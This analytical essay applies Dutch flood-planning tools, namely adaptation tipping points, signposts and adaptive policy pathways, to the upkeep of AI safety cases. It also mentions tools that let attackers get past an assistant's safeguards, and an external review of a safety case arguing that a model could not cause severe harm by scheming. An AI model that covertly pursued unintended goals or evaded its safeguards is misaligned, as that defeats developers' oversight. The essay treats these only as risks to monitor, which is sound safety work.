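# Adaptation tipping points and adaptive policy pathways as models for AI reassessment triggers

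## Plans and safety arguments that depend on a changing world

Flood planners in the Netherlands developed adaptation tipping points and adaptive policy pathways as planning tools for situations in which nobody can forecast the conditions a policy will face. An adaptation tipping point is the condition, such as a given sea level, at which a policy will stop meeting its objective. Planners identify this point in advance, prepare policies that could take over, and monitor signs that the switch is due. Few people have yet applied the method to artificial intelligence (AI), but AI developers who argue that their systems are safe face a similar problem.

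Engineers design a dike for an assumed sea level. If the sea rises past that level, the dike no longer gives the intended protection, even if it is still structurally sound. A developer who argues that an AI system is safe enough to release also makes assumptions about the world, for instance that attackers lack certain tools. If attackers acquire those tools, the argument fails even though the system hasn't changed. Inspecting only the dike or the system won't reveal the problem, so someone also has to check whether the assumptions still hold and know when to do so.

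### Deep uncertainty

The dike is hard to plan mainly because planners don't know how far the sea will rise. *How an economic and financial perspective could guide transformational adaptation* (Van Ginkel, Rijken and colleagues, 2025) cites a very likely range of less than 3 metres by 2200, and a range of 3 to 8 metres if ice caps become unstable.

Planners call this kind of ignorance deep uncertainty. *Adapt or Perish* (Walker, 2014) calls uncertainty deep when analysts don't know, or decision-makers disagree about, at least one of three things: which models describe the system, how probable the different values of its key variables are, and how to value the possible outcomes. RAND, an American research organisation that did much to develop the field, gives nearly the same definition in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*. Ordinary statistical uncertainty is milder. For example, an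 engineer with long records can estimate how often a storm will push the water to a given height above its mean level, but the records help much less in estimating how fast the mean will rise over the next century.

Planners usually make a forecast and then act on it. Walker describes two versions of this "predict-and-act" approach. In one, planners pick the most likely future, often by extending a trend, and choose the plan that does best in it. In the other, they pick a handful of futures and choose a plan that does acceptably in all of them. In *Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty (DMDU)*, a lesson on a US government climate site, Lempert and Miro acknowledge that forecasting first works well while the uncertainties are small.

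Planning for a single forecast works badly under deep uncertainty. Suppose planners expect one metre of sea-level rise by 2100 and build a dike for one metre. If the sea rises two metres, the dike will be too low decades earlier than planned. If it rises only thirty centimetres, they will have spent money and taken up countryside for height that nobody needed. Walker expects building for the worst case to be very costly and still leave planners open to surprises nobody anticipated. More research today won't solve the problem either, because some of these uncertainties shrink only as time passes.

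If an uncertainty can be resolved only by waiting, and not by more research, it makes sense for planners to commit only to what is needed now and to decide in advance what to monitor and how to respond when it changes. Walker calls this dynamic robustness, meaning that a plan holds up because its owners have arranged to alter it.

### The Dutch flood setting

About 26% of the Netherlands lies below sea level, and about half is exposed to flooding from the sea or rivers, according to van Ginkel and colleagues. The Randstad, the ring of cities in the low-lying west, contains almost half of the population and almost half of the economy. The country spends around 2 billion euros a year on flood protection, about 0.5% of the national budget.

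Dutch law sets how much flood protection people must have. By 2050 at the latest, nobody behind a dike should face a yearly risk of death from flooding above 1 in 100,000, according to the *Delta decision* of the Delta Programme, the national programme for flood protection, fresh water and climate adaptation. Standards for individual dikes, dunes, dams and storm surge barriers took effect on 1 January 2017 under the Water Act, which became part of the Environment Act in 2024. For the Randstad, these standards correspond to floods expected once in 1,000 to once in 30,000 years. Having a legal standard matters as much as its value, because a definite objective makes it possible to ask at what sea level a given dike will stop meeting the standard.

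Meeting the standards takes decades. Most of the primary defences do not yet comply, and the upgrade may involve about 2,000 kilometres of dike. Since the current programme began in 2014, the authorities have upgraded or declared safe 219 kilometres. They plan projects on another 887 kilometres for 2025 to 2036, which would leave roughly 900 for the years up to 2050. The previous major building effort, the Delta Works, was no quicker. This system of dams and barriers in the southwest followed the flood of 1953 and was completed in 1997, according to *Risk-based principles for defining and managing water security*. A planner who waits until the sea reaches the design level will therefore start far too late.

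The Delta Works also show how a design can depend on an assumption about the world. Their designers wanted the structures to last 100 to 200 years, so they allowed for a rising sea. *A history of futures* (Haasnoot and Middelkoop, 2012), a review of six decades of Dutch water planning, found that the designers took the rate of rise from past measurements and did not consider that climate change might speed it up. Later plans were also vulnerable to a faster rise than expected. The 2014 national strategy anticipated about 1 metre by 2100, but van Ginkel and colleagues recount that a 2018 publication raised the possibility of more than 2 metres and set off a national debate.

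Flood protection can become outdated for reasons other than sea level rise. The Dutch derived their earlier protection levels in the 1960s, and by the time of the Delta Programme those levels no longer suited the country, according to *Implementing new flood protection standards* (Klijn, Asselman and colleagues, 2016). The population and economy had grown, so the same breach would have drowned more people and destroyed more property. Klijn and colleagues point out that the replacement standards rest on a single, rather pessimistic scenario for about 2050, although the government that adopted them says it plans adaptively. Even planners who have thought hard about deep uncertainty seem to find it hard to give up a single forecast when they have to write a number into law.

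### Safety cases and external premises

A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, British nuclear regulation formally introduced the safety case in 1965, and other industries with dangerous equipment adopted it. Unlike a test report, it must explain why the evidence is sufficient. Engineers are supposed to keep it up to date from the start of development until they retire the system. The AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in the published frameworks that govern their most capable models. However, Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers have adopted safety cases as a way to justify release but paid less attention to keeping them up to date.

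The following argument concerns an AI assistant that could help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack if its safeguards failed. It is similar to, but much simpler than, the detailed argument in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025).

1. *Premise about the model:* skilled testers needed many weeks of work to get past the assistant's safeguards.
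2. *External premise:* real attackers have no better tools for getting past safeguards than the testers had.
3. *Inference:* attackers would therefore need at least as many weeks, and few amateurs will spend that long.
4. *Conclusion:* releasing the assistant adds little to the risk of a serious cyberattack.

The first line reports a laboratory result, and it remains an accurate record as long as the developer doesn't change the system. The second line is an external premise, a statement about the world outside the AI system that must be true for the safety case to hold. If someone starts selling a program that gets past such safeguards in an afternoon, the second line becomes false and the conclusion loses its support, even though the assistant has not changed and the test results still stand. The assistant might still be safe, since amateurs may lack the other skills an attack requires,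 but the developer can no longer use this argument to show that.

The second line compares testers with attackers, and the developer controls only the testers' side. It can hire better testers and equip them well, but what attackers can obtain keeps changing after the tests end. Clymer and colleagues allow for this in their example, where testers keep working after release and search black markets and social media for new methods, as real attackers would. This keeps the comparison more up to date than a single round of tests does, but it still depends on the testers finding a new tool about as soon as the attackers do.

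A developer can hardly write a safety case without external premises, because the definition of a safety case ties the argument to a setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components of a safety case: objectives, argument, evidence and scope, which is the set of conditions under which the argument is valid. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) illustrates such conditions with a worked case about a company called RobotCorp. The case names the things it relies on but does not assure: the underlying AI agent as supplied, the internet, the company's own corporate functions, the legislative and regulatory environment, and the person who makes the decision. Several of these can change even if RobotCorp keeps its own configuration of the agent fixed.

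Other safety cases leave such dependencies unstated. In 2025 Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). Six outside reviewers spent three months on it and reported in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that if the company was assuming the rest of the world to be isolated from its systems and unaffected by the model's internal use, it had not made this clear. They warned that without a defined way of maintaining its validity, even a well-constructed case "degrades silently as the system and its environment evolve". The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on release or had published it as research. The problem seems to extend beyond this one case. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a paper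 on managing the doubts that could overturn a safety case, says that current frameworks typically lack a mechanism for revisiting speculative doubts, such as an expected change in regulation, when conditions shift.

### When to look again

The simplest remedy is to review plans on a fixed schedule. The Dutch review the course of the Delta Programme every six years. The second review concluded that continuing on the present course is not an option (Deltaprogramma, 2025). The resulting plan includes early preparation for the end of the storm surge barriers' working life, which the programme expects in the second half of the century (Deltaprogramma, 2026). Scheduled reviews can evidently produce uncomfortable findings, and their great advantage is that they begin even if nobody has noticed a change.

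Setting a review interval still requires a forecast that nothing decisive will happen before the next review. Over six years, that forecast is fairly safe for a dike, which engineers commonly design to last about 50. Google DeepMind's scheming case covered immediate successors of the model within four months, and the outside reviewers still objected that this boundary was informal and lacked measurable criteria. If attackers acquire a new tool in the second week of a four-month interval, the old conclusion stays in effect until the interval ends.

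Accidents also start reviews, because they persuade the public when warnings have not. Dutch flood policy owes a good deal to them. The engineer Johan van Veen warned of a disastrous flood from the 1930s, but almost no one listened, according to Canon van Nederland's *The disastrous night of 1953*. Towards the end of January 1953, he submitted his Delta Plan to his superiors at the ministry. The dikes gave way a few days later, 1,835 people died, and the authorities quickly began to carry out his plan. *Explaining the adaptation gap in Dutch coastal risk management through lock-in mechanisms*, summarising earlier studies, describes flood events as an important booster for policy change.

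If a failure is what triggers reassessment, the accident has to happen first. A quiet period is also weak evidence about a rare danger. Suppose a dike is meant to fail no more than once in 10,000 years, but a rising sea has made it ten times as likely to fail, or once in 1,000 years. The chance of thirty years without a failure is 99.7% for the dike as intended and 97.0% for the weakened one, so an observer would almost certainly see no flood in either case. Haasnoot and Middelkoop make the related point that a decision to do nothing can look good in hindsight merely because no extreme event occurred. Safety cases for AI systems are often about severe and rare harms, so a clean record after release is similarly weak evidence that their assumptions about the outside world still hold.

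The remaining option is to fix a condition in advance and reassess the plan when it occurs. In Walker's version, planners first list what must be true for the plan to succeed. They then choose signposts, which are indicators related to those requirements, and give each a trigger value at which the plan calls for action or reassessment. The Maeslant barrier, a pair of movable gates that protects Rotterdam, suggests how this might work. Watersnoodmuseum's *Maeslant Storm Surge Barrier* gives two design requirements. The gates had to close when the water reached 3 metres above sea level, but no more than once or twice in ten years, because the port needs an open channel. As the sea rises, ordinary storms will reach the 3-metre mark more often. A planner could therefore decide today, without waiting for a flood or guessing a date, that a certain amount of sea-level rise obliges the government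 to reconsider the barrier. The planner could choose an amount that comes well before the closures become intolerably frequent.

The weakness of such a condition is that someone must think of it beforehand. An external premise that nobody wrote down will have no signpost, though a review held on a schedule or after an accident may catch what the planners missed. Lawmakers have sensibly combined these methods. The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), which covers industrial sites that hold dangerous substances, requires operators to review their safety reports at least every five years, after a major accident, and whenever new facts or new technical knowledge justify it. The clause about new facts resembles a condition set in advance, but it does not specify which facts count. The operator and the authority must therefore decide that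 after the facts have arrived, when one of them may have reasons to prefer no review. A reassessment trigger avoids this problem because it is a condition, fixed beforehand, that obliges someone to re-examine the safety case when it occurs. Some AI developers' policies and some laws already contain such triggers.

Dutch flood planners can measure a dike against a legal standard, and they usually have years to prepare the next one. An AI developer may have set its own standard, and the tools available to attackers can change between model releases. Whether the planners' method works for AI depends on whether anyone can observe an external premise weakening and still have enough time to act.

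## 1993–2010: from monitored assumptions to adaptation tipping points

The signposts that flood planners use come from RAND's work for the United States Army. From about 1989, RAND helped the Army plan its doctrine for up to 30 years ahead. The Army's planners had been extending current trends to produce one believable future, but the collapse of the Soviet empire showed that such a projection was of little use. RAND's researchers proposed starting from the plan instead and identifying its assumptions.

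### Assumption-Based Planning

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes the method in five steps. Planners identify the important assumptions behind an existing plan, work out which of them could fail, choose signposts, define actions to protect the assumptions, and define actions to prepare for their failure.

An assumption is important in this sense if its failure would require significant changes to the organisation's plans. The Army's assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective was important because the new doctrine made little sense without them. Its assumption that it would fight alongside other nations' forces was not, even though it spent a lot of money preparing to do so, because it would have operated in much the same way without allies.

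Organisations rarely write all their assumptions down. To find the missing ones, Dewar and colleagues suggest looking for places where the plan makes a real choice and asking what the world must be like for that choice to be right. An army that stresses attack over defence, for example, is probably assuming something about the wars it expects to fight. The team read the Army's draft doctrine, interviewed the people who wrote it, and agreed with them on 23 assumptions, eight of them unstated. Looking back at a sample of the list, the team thought that only the unstated ones were arguably important. This is one team's judgement of a few items, but it is plausible, because people have usually given some thought to an assumption they have written down. Safety case writers can expect the same problem with their external premises.

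The second step is to identify which assumptions could plausibly fail within the period the plan covers. Planners are often tempted to predict what will happen instead. To avoid this, the team asked 16 experts, almost half of them serving officers, to imagine that they had just woken from a 30-year sleep. The experts could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before working out what the Army should now be doing. One question was whether the United States still acted as the world's policeman. From these questions, the team learned which changes the experts thought possible and relevant. It then matched the changes to the assumptions they would overturn, and carried four pairs forward. The team did the matching by discussion, without a systematic procedure.

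Dewar and colleagues warn planners against shortening the list by dropping whatever seems unlikely. Their example is the Army's former assumption that it would keep large forces in Europe. That assumption could have failed because an enemy overran Europe, because the Europeans asked the Americans to leave, or because American voters wanted the troops home. It failed because the threat disappeared, which planners would not have picked as the most plausible reason.

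The third step is to choose signposts, which must be clear and hard to fake. The team found clear signposts much easier to define for weapons than for politics, although the political ones were harder to fake. New weapons go through public demonstrations before armies deploy them, and the time between the two is fairly well known, so a demonstration gives a rough timetable for the assumption's decline. Weapons can still arrive as a surprise, as anti-tank weapons did in the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. Among the political signposts, United Nations intervention in three of the next four conflicts would suggest, but not prove, that the UN was taking over America's policing role. For a related future, in which the Army turned to domestic work, a workshop tried hard but could not name any event that would clearly mark the change.

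The last two steps are shaping and hedging actions. A shaping action tries to keep an assumption true, or occasionally to make it fail when the planners would prefer that. A hedging action prepares the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway. People organising a picnic can do little shaping because they can't stop the rain, but they can hedge by clearing a space indoors and putting the barbecue under the eaves. In a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar's matching signpost for an outdoor dinner is a forecast that morning of rain in the evening.

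Dewar and colleagues retell a larger example from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform in the Troll gas field, on the assumption that gas prices would stay high. Its planners saw that a friendlier Soviet Union might be allowed to sell far more gas to Western Europe, which would lower the price. They watched relations between the two sides and listed politicians who might lead a Soviet reform, including Mikhail Gorbachev. As hedges, Shell cut the cost of the platform and declined to buy other oil companies at the high prices of the day. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier. The example may not be typical, since people tend to retell the cases in which planning paid off.

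No organisation can take every shaping and hedging action at once, so the 1993 report includes a test for deciding which can wait. If planners expect a warning that an assumption is failing, they can wait if the warning is longer than the lead time, which is the time needed to decide on an action, prepare it and carry it out until it takes effect. If they expect no warning, they can wait only if the action would still help when started after the failure. Otherwise they should consider acting now, even though the assumption may never fail. Flood planners later made the same comparison between warning and lead time in nearly all their work.

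The evidence that Assumption-Based Planning works is thin, as its inventors admit. They could not rerun history with a different plan, so they judged the method by whether planners found it useful, and reported that Army planners did.

### Triggers and prepared responses

Assumption-Based Planning identifies what an organisation should watch, but is less definite about what should happen when a signpost changes. RAND's *Adaptive Policies, Policy Analysis, and Civil Aviation Policymaking* (1997) proposed attaching triggers for contingency plans to the signposts. It also proposed setting limits to the validity of the analysis behind a policy, and reassessing the policy if a limit is crossed. Because such a limit applies to the argument for a policy as well as the policy itself, it is a close precursor of a reassessment trigger for a safety case.

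In 2001, Walker and colleagues developed these ideas into what they called adaptive policymaking. Walker later described the design in five steps, under the name Dynamic Adaptive Planning. Planners set objectives and constraints, assemble a basic plan, protect it against the weaknesses they can see, set up monitoring, and prepare responses in case a trigger value is reached. They monitor performance signposts, which show whether the plan is achieving its goals, and environment signposts, which show whether outside conditions are getting in its way.

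The main addition is the prepared response. Planners carry out the studies, draw up the engineering designs, or arrange the political and financial support in advance, and keep the results until a trigger is reached. Less work then remains, which shortens the lead time. Most responses adjust the basic plan without changing its goals. Planners reassess the whole plan only if monitoring shows that it can no longer achieve its intended outcomes, or if the goals themselves change.

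Without that distinction, planners would have to reconsider every decision whenever conditions changed. A port authority might respond to slightly faster sea-level rise by bringing forward some maintenance, and reconsider the port's location only if no affordable measure could keep it open. But planners still have to choose the trigger values, which a list of vulnerabilities doesn't provide. Dutch water planners found a way to calculate such limits while working on a more mundane problem.

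### The climate scenarios of 2006

In 2003 the Dutch authorities agreed that the regional water boards should prepare for climate change using at least the central estimate for 2050. In 2006 the national weather institute, KNMI, published four new scenarios. Two assumed a temperature rise of 1°C and two a rise of 2°C, and the scenarios within each pair differed in how much air circulation over Europe would change. Haasnoot and Middelkoop recount that the water boards could no longer follow the 2003 agreement, because none of the four scenarios was a central one.

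To find a new rule, the steering group of LBOW, the national consultative body for water policy, decided on 29 March 2007 to set up a working group on uniform use of the scenarios, with members from three ministries, the water boards, the provinces and the municipalities. The revised agreement of 2008 prescribed one of the four scenarios for each type of water problem, with a moderately dry one for drought. A year later KNMI reviewed the evidence and concluded that the scenarios with less warming were less plausible than the others, which left the drought rule out of date again.

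Each update could force planners to redo their work because they started with a climate scenario for 2050, derived river flows and sea levels from it, and then designed measures to suit. A national water policy document of the period, quoted by Haasnoot and Middelkoop, warned that a steady supply of new scenarios might lead officials to postpone decisions. The policy aimed to use the latest science but also to keep assumptions fixed long enough to build something.

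Planners at Deltares, a Dutch research institute for water, got around this by reversing the calculation. They first asked how much change the existing policy could withstand, then used scenarios to see when that much change might arrive. Jeuken, Kwadijk and van Waveren (2008) presented interim results for the country's main water system in *De klimaatbestendigheid van Nederland Waterland*, a report for the national water agency. They called the limits *knikpunten*, roughly "bending points", which became "adaptation tipping points" in English.

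The English name causes some confusion because "tipping point" usually means a sudden change in something that was stable, such as an ice sheet. An adaptation tipping point needn't involve any sudden event, and the sea can rise past one without anyone noticing.

### Working out a tipping point

Kwadijk, Haasnoot and colleagues (2010), in *Using adaptation tipping points to prepare for climate change and sea level rise*, applied the method to flood defence, drinking water supply and the protection of Rotterdam's harbour. For each, they examined how long current management would keep meeting its objectives under different climate scenarios. They found that in the west of the Netherlands, climate change and sea-level rise were more likely to threaten the fresh water supply than to cause flooding. This was useful in a country that puts so much effort into flood defence, because policymakers could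 see which problem would probably reach them first. They could not have learned this from a projection of sea level in 2100.

The Maeslant barrier, which should close no more than once or twice in ten years, can illustrate the calculation, with simplified numbers. Its gates close at a fixed water level, and when it opened in 1997 engineers expected the water to reach that level about once in ten years. Suppose that storm levels 70 centimetres higher are ten times as rare. A rise in mean sea level of *s* metres then has the same effect on the gates as lowering the closing level by *s* metres, and the expected number of closures a year is

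f(s) = 0.1 × 10^(s / 0.7).

The objective permits at most two closures in ten years, or 0.2 a year. Setting f(s) to 0.2 gives a tipping point of s = 0.7 × log₁₀(2), or about 0.21 metres. This calculation uses no forecast of sea-level rise. Scenarios are needed only to estimate when the tipping point will be reached. The table shows this for a slow and a fast rise, counting from the opening of the barrier, and includes a second, looser objective for comparison.

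| Objective for the port | Tipping point | Reached at 4 mm a year | Reached at 12 mm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most two closures in ten years | 0.21 m | after 53 years | after 18 years |
| At most one closure a year | 0.70 m | after 175 years | after 58 years |

If climate scientists revise their scenarios, the last two columns change but the tipping points do not. Klijn, Kreibich and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptive flood risk management planning based on a comprehensive flood risk conceptualisation*, regard this as the practical advantage of the approach, because planners need only compare the old threshold with the new projections. Kwadijk and colleagues report that policymakers also found it useful to have uncertainty expressed as the period for which a strategy remains effective. An official may find it easier to act on an estimate that a barrier will last between 18 and 53 years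 than on a range of sea levels for 2100. The approach has since spread to climate science. Hermans, Malagón-Santos and colleagues, in *The timing of decreasing coastal flood protection due to sea-level rise*, criticise the use of projections for arbitrary future years and instead estimate when extreme sea levels will become more frequent than local defences can handle.

The tipping point still depends on a model. If storm levels only 50 centimetres higher were ten times as rare, the first tipping point would fall from 0.21 to 0.15 metres. The limit for fresh water is harder to set, because salt water moves up the rivers both when the sea is high and when the rivers are low, so no single sea level marks it. Reversing the calculation protects a plan against revised climate forecasts, but not against a mistaken understanding of how the climate affects the objective, which is also part of deep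 uncertainty.

For some policies, the limit is how fast the sea rises rather than how high. The Dutch protect their coast mainly with dikes, which they can raise, and with sand, which they can keep adding. Klijn and colleagues report that this policy could continue for at least several centuries if the sea rises no faster than 1.5 metres per century, presumably because the work must keep pace with the water. But unstable ice caps might raise the sea by 3 to 8 metres by 2200. That would average roughly 1.7 to 4.6 metres per century, which is too fast for the policy to continue.

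Klijn and colleagues point out that other ways of managing floods might perform better, cost less or bring more side benefits long before dikes and sand reach their limit. The tipping point gives the latest time by which a replacement must be working, but planners may have good reasons to switch earlier.

Planners work out the limit in advance so that a replacement can take over before the current policy reaches it. In the example, suppose a new barrier takes 20 years to agree on, design and build. Under the slow rise, the government could wait 33 years before starting. Under the fast rise, it would have had to start two years before the old barrier opened. If it started only at the tipping point, the new barrier would be 20 years late in both cases. In 2012 and 2013, Dutch researchers built this lead time into whole sequences of policies, called pathways.

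### How the objective moves the tipping point

Both rows of the table describe the same barrier in the same sea. If the port accepts one closure a year instead of two in ten years, the tipping point moves from 0.21 to 0.70 metres and the barrier lasts more than three times as long without being modified. The authorities could also let the water rise higher before closing the gates. This would spare the port some closures and delay its tipping point, but the tipping point for flood protection would come earlier because the dikes behind the barrier would have to hold back more water.

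Dutch governments have both loosened and tightened their water objectives. Haasnoot and Middelkoop describe how the national government at first aimed to supply all users, but from the 1980s took measures only where the benefits exceeded the costs. A dry summer that leaves some farmers short of water is a failure under the first objective, but may not be under the second if preventing the shortage would have cost more than the lost crops. When new flood standards took effect at the start of 2017, a dike that had met its old standard the day before could fall short of a stricter new one.

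The choice of objective also determines which changes matter. Engineers commonly define flood risk as the probability of a flood multiplied by its consequences. If the law limits only the probability, planners can express a dike's tipping point as a sea level and ignore what people build behind it. If the law limits the expected damage, every new housing estate uses up part of the margin. Doubling the value of the property behind the dike then halves the permitted probability of flooding, which uses up as much margin as 21 centimetres of sea-level rise under the storm assumption used for the barrier. A planner who monitored only sea level would miss this. In the Netherlands, economic development will probably add more to flood risk by 2050 than climate change will.

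Some objectives aren't stated as numbers. Planners can then ask the people concerned what they would find unacceptable, or settle for a ranking, for example that one measure can cope with more sea-level rise than another. They can use a ranking to decide the order of measures, but not when to start building them.

Because the objective is a choice, whoever controls it can postpone a tipping point by lowering the objective. Sometimes that is reasonable, as when a port finds that it can tolerate more closures than it once feared. The change is harder to trust when the people who relax the objective would also have to pay for the replacement. Dutch flood standards are at least written into law, so relaxing one takes a public decision. An AI developer that sets its own standard of acceptable risk could similarly keep a safety case valid by accepting more risk after an external premise has weakened.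 If the developer records the objective alongside the limit derived from it, outsiders can at least see which has changed.

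## 2012–2013: arranging policies into pathways

A tipping point gives planners a deadline for replacing a policy. A sensible choice of replacement depends on how long each candidate would last and which options it would leave open afterwards. *Exploring pathways for sustainable water management in river deltas* (Haasnoot, Middelkoop and colleagues, 2012) laid out these choices for an invented river as a set of pathways, in which each policy takes over before the previous one stops meeting the objective. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combined these pathways with the adaptive policymaking that Walker and colleagues had proposed in 2001.

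Adaptive policymaking gave planners little help in finding a plan's weaknesses or putting actions in order. It also didn't specify when to guard against a weakness immediately and when only to monitor it. The pathways approach put actions in order and estimated how long each would last, but it gave no guidance on turning the resulting map of possibilities into a plan. The combined method keeps the map and adds three elements of adaptive policymaking: asking in advance how a plan could fail, preparing responses, and monitoring for the trigger values that activate those responses.

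### From objective to monitoring

Haasnoot and colleagues set out ten steps and illustrated them with the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake that stores fresh water for dry periods.

1. Describe the system, the constraints and the main uncertainties, and define success in terms that someone can measure. For the lake, success meant no floods, no harm to nature, and a shortage of fresh water no more than once in ten years, all for the next century.
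2. Compare present and possible future conditions with this definition, supposing that policy stays the same. The scenarios included 35 to 85 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2100 and a Dutch population of anywhere from 12 to 24 million.
3. List actions that could close the gaps. Water managers could store more water by raising the lake in spring, or reduce demand by persuading farmers to grow crops that tolerate salt and drought.
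4. Estimate how well each action would work and when it would reach its tipping point, and drop the ineffective ones. Raising the lake by 10 centimetres would suffice until 2050 to 2060, and raising it by 1.1 metres until after 2100.
5. Join the remaining actions into pathways and draw the map, leaving out sequences that make no sense.
6. Choose two to four preferred pathways that suit people with different values.
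7. Add signposts, trigger values and prepared responses that keep each preferred pathway on course.
8. Write the plan, separating what to do now, what to do now so that later policies stay possible, and what to postpone.
9. Carry out the immediate actions.
10. Monitor the signposts, and start, change or stop actions when the signposts reach their trigger values.

Planners may have to return from step 4 to step 3 if too few actions survive. In a textbook chapter, Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019) grouped the ten steps into seven without changing the reasoning.

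Step 6 deals with disagreement about values, which is part of deep uncertainty. For the IJsselmeer, the 2013 paper describes three stereotypes: people who trust the government to control the water, people who put nature and equality first, and people who rely on markets and new technology. They would end up on different pathways, but all of them could accept more efficient water use in the surrounding regions as a first step, so they could start without agreeing on the rest of the century. Real farmers and water boards might not have agreed as easily as these stereotypes.

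The dates in step 4 were rough. Nobody had a model of the lower Rhine fast enough to simulate many futures, so Haasnoot and colleagues relied on expert judgement and earlier model results. They first estimated that current policy for the IJsselmeer would suffice for about 30 years. Newer model results suggested that the first estimates matched a much stricter objective, a shortage once in 100 years, and that current policy might last about 50 years if the objective were a shortage once in ten years. They argue that the date of a tipping point need only be roughly right, so an estimate of 50 years could turn out to be 40 or 60, but the IJsselmeer correction was 20 years, twice that margin.

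### How to read a pathways map

A pathways map resembles a metro map. Time runs from left to right, so planners can only move rightward, and each policy has its own horizontal line. The line ends at a terminal, drawn as a short vertical bar, where the policy reaches its tipping point. Circles mark transfer stations, where planners can move to another line. A reader starts at the left on the current policy, follows it to its terminal, and picks one of the lines that connect there. Any route that reaches the right-hand edge meets the objective for the whole period.

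The timing of a tipping point depends on the scenario, so the map has a separate time scale along the bottom for each scenario. The same terminal might line up with 2050 on one scale and 2080 on another. A dashed line marks a stretch where a policy still works in some scenarios but has already failed in others. Planners who stay on a dashed line are relying on the worse scenarios not happening.

All complete routes meet the minimum objective, so planners choose between them using a scorecard beside the map that lists each pathway's costs, benefits and side effects. A speaker quoted in *Using an adaptation pathways approach to explore the solution space* (Maven's Notebook, 2024) described the purpose as "knowing what the options are and also when to start switching".

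The map works best when planners can reduce their goals to one main objective. The IJsselmeer has to provide both fresh water and safety from floods, and a policy for one affects the other. Haasnoot and colleagues could describe this connection in words because they considered only two flood policies. With many policies in several regions, there are too many pathways to draw by hand, and planners need a computer to search for the promising ones.

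### The Waas River

The 2012 study uses an invented river, the Waas, which is a simplified version of the Waal, a branch of the Rhine. Ships on the Waas carry most of the region's bulk goods, but in dry spells the water is too shallow for them. Over the past 25 years, ships could not sail on an average of 29 days a year. The objective is to reduce this to 2% of the time, or about 7 days a year. A policy reaches its tipping point when the number of days ships cannot sail exceeds this limit four years in a row.

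Haasnoot and colleagues simulated 30 possible futures from 2000 to 2100, generating ten different weather series for each of three climate scenarios. The scenarios were no climate change, mild change, and a high-end case with 2°C of warming and 19% less summer rain by 2100. Each scenario needed several series because rainfall varies so much from year to year that one run of dry summers could make a good policy look bad.

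They then tested four measures. Shippers could replace their 6,000-tonne ships with medium (3,000-tonne) or small (300-tonne) ships, which need less water. The authorities could deepen the channel through small- or large-scale dredging. The table combines the tipping points in the 2019 chapter with averages from *Appendixes to the article Exploring pathways for sustainable water management*, converted from percentages into days.

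| Policy | Average days a year without shipping, high-end scenario | Median tipping point, high-end scenario | Earliest tipping point in any future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current large ships | 49 | 2003 | 2003 |
| Medium ships | 36 | 2004 | 2004 |
| Small-scale dredging | 3 | 2082 | 2077 |
| Large-scale dredging | 2 | after 2100 | after 2100 |
| Small ships | 1 | after 2100 | after 2100 |

Current policy fails as soon as the four-year rule allows, and using medium ships delays failure by only one year. In the high-end scenario, small-scale dredging keeps the average at 3 days a year, well within the limit of 7, but still reaches a tipping point around 2082 because the dry years come late in the century. An analyst who looked only at the average for the century would have concluded that small-scale dredging never fails.

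The 2019 chapter compares nine pathways through these measures. Those that begin with medium ships waste money because the new fleet would need another measure to support it almost immediately. Small ships or large-scale dredging would work for the whole century in every simulated future, but small ships require a large investment at the start, and large-scale dredging disturbs the river decades before anyone needs that much depth. Haasnoot and colleagues also object that both choices leave the plan inflexible.

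They prefer three pathways, all of which begin with small-scale dredging. Later the authorities could switch to small ships or large-scale dredging, or keep the small-scale dredging and add medium ships. The combination lasts until 2100 even in the high-end scenario, although neither measure would last that long alone. In the two milder scenarios, small-scale dredging typically lasts beyond 2100 by itself, so the authorities would not have to pay for another measure.

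Small-scale dredging is also cheaper than a new fleet, although the published figures seem to contain a mistake. Either new fleet costs 40 million euros over the century. The chapter lists small-scale dredging at 15,000 to 20,000 euros a year and large-scale dredging at 180,000 to 220,000. The appendix derives these figures from the port of Rotterdam, where dredging 5 million cubic metres costs 11 to 14 million euros. At that price, the 70,000 cubic metres of small-scale dredging would cost about 150,000 to 200,000 euros a year, ten times the published figure. The total over the century would be 15 to 20 million euros, still no more than half the price of a fleet. The 800,000 cubic metres of large-scale dredging would cost roughly 180 to 220 million over the same period. Small-scale dredging therefore still makes sense as the first step, but large-scale dredging becomes a much less attractive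 way to continue.

The 2012 study also examined floods on the Waas, where a policy failed once total damage passed 2.5 billion euros. Doubling or halving that limit, to represent people who tolerate more or less damage, changed the tipping points more than switching climate scenarios did. Planners who argue only about which climate scenario to use may be overlooking the larger uncertainty.

### The decision point

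Once planners know when a policy will fail, they can work out when they must choose its successor. Suppose they choose it at time *s* and its lead time is *L*. It then takes effect at *s* + *L*. To avoid a gap, this must be no later than the tipping point *T*, so *s* can be no later than *T* − *L*. This latest moment is the decision point:

decision point = time of the tipping point − lead time of the next policy.

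The 2013 paper uses the term differently, to mean a place on the map where the preferred pathways diverge, but it also notes that most actions need lead time.

Each possible successor has its own lead time, so one policy can have several decision points. For the Waas, suppose the authorities need 5 years to arrange large-scale dredging. Suppose also that they need 5 years to pass a rule requiring small ships, and that shippers then replace their vessels as these wear out. The study's cost estimates assume that a ship lasts 20 years, so the lead time for switching to small ships is 25 years.

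| Successor to small-scale dredging | Lead time | Decision point if dredging fails in 2082 | Decision point if dredging fails in 2077 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale dredging | 5 years | 2077 | 2072 |
| Small ships | 25 years | 2057 | 2052 |

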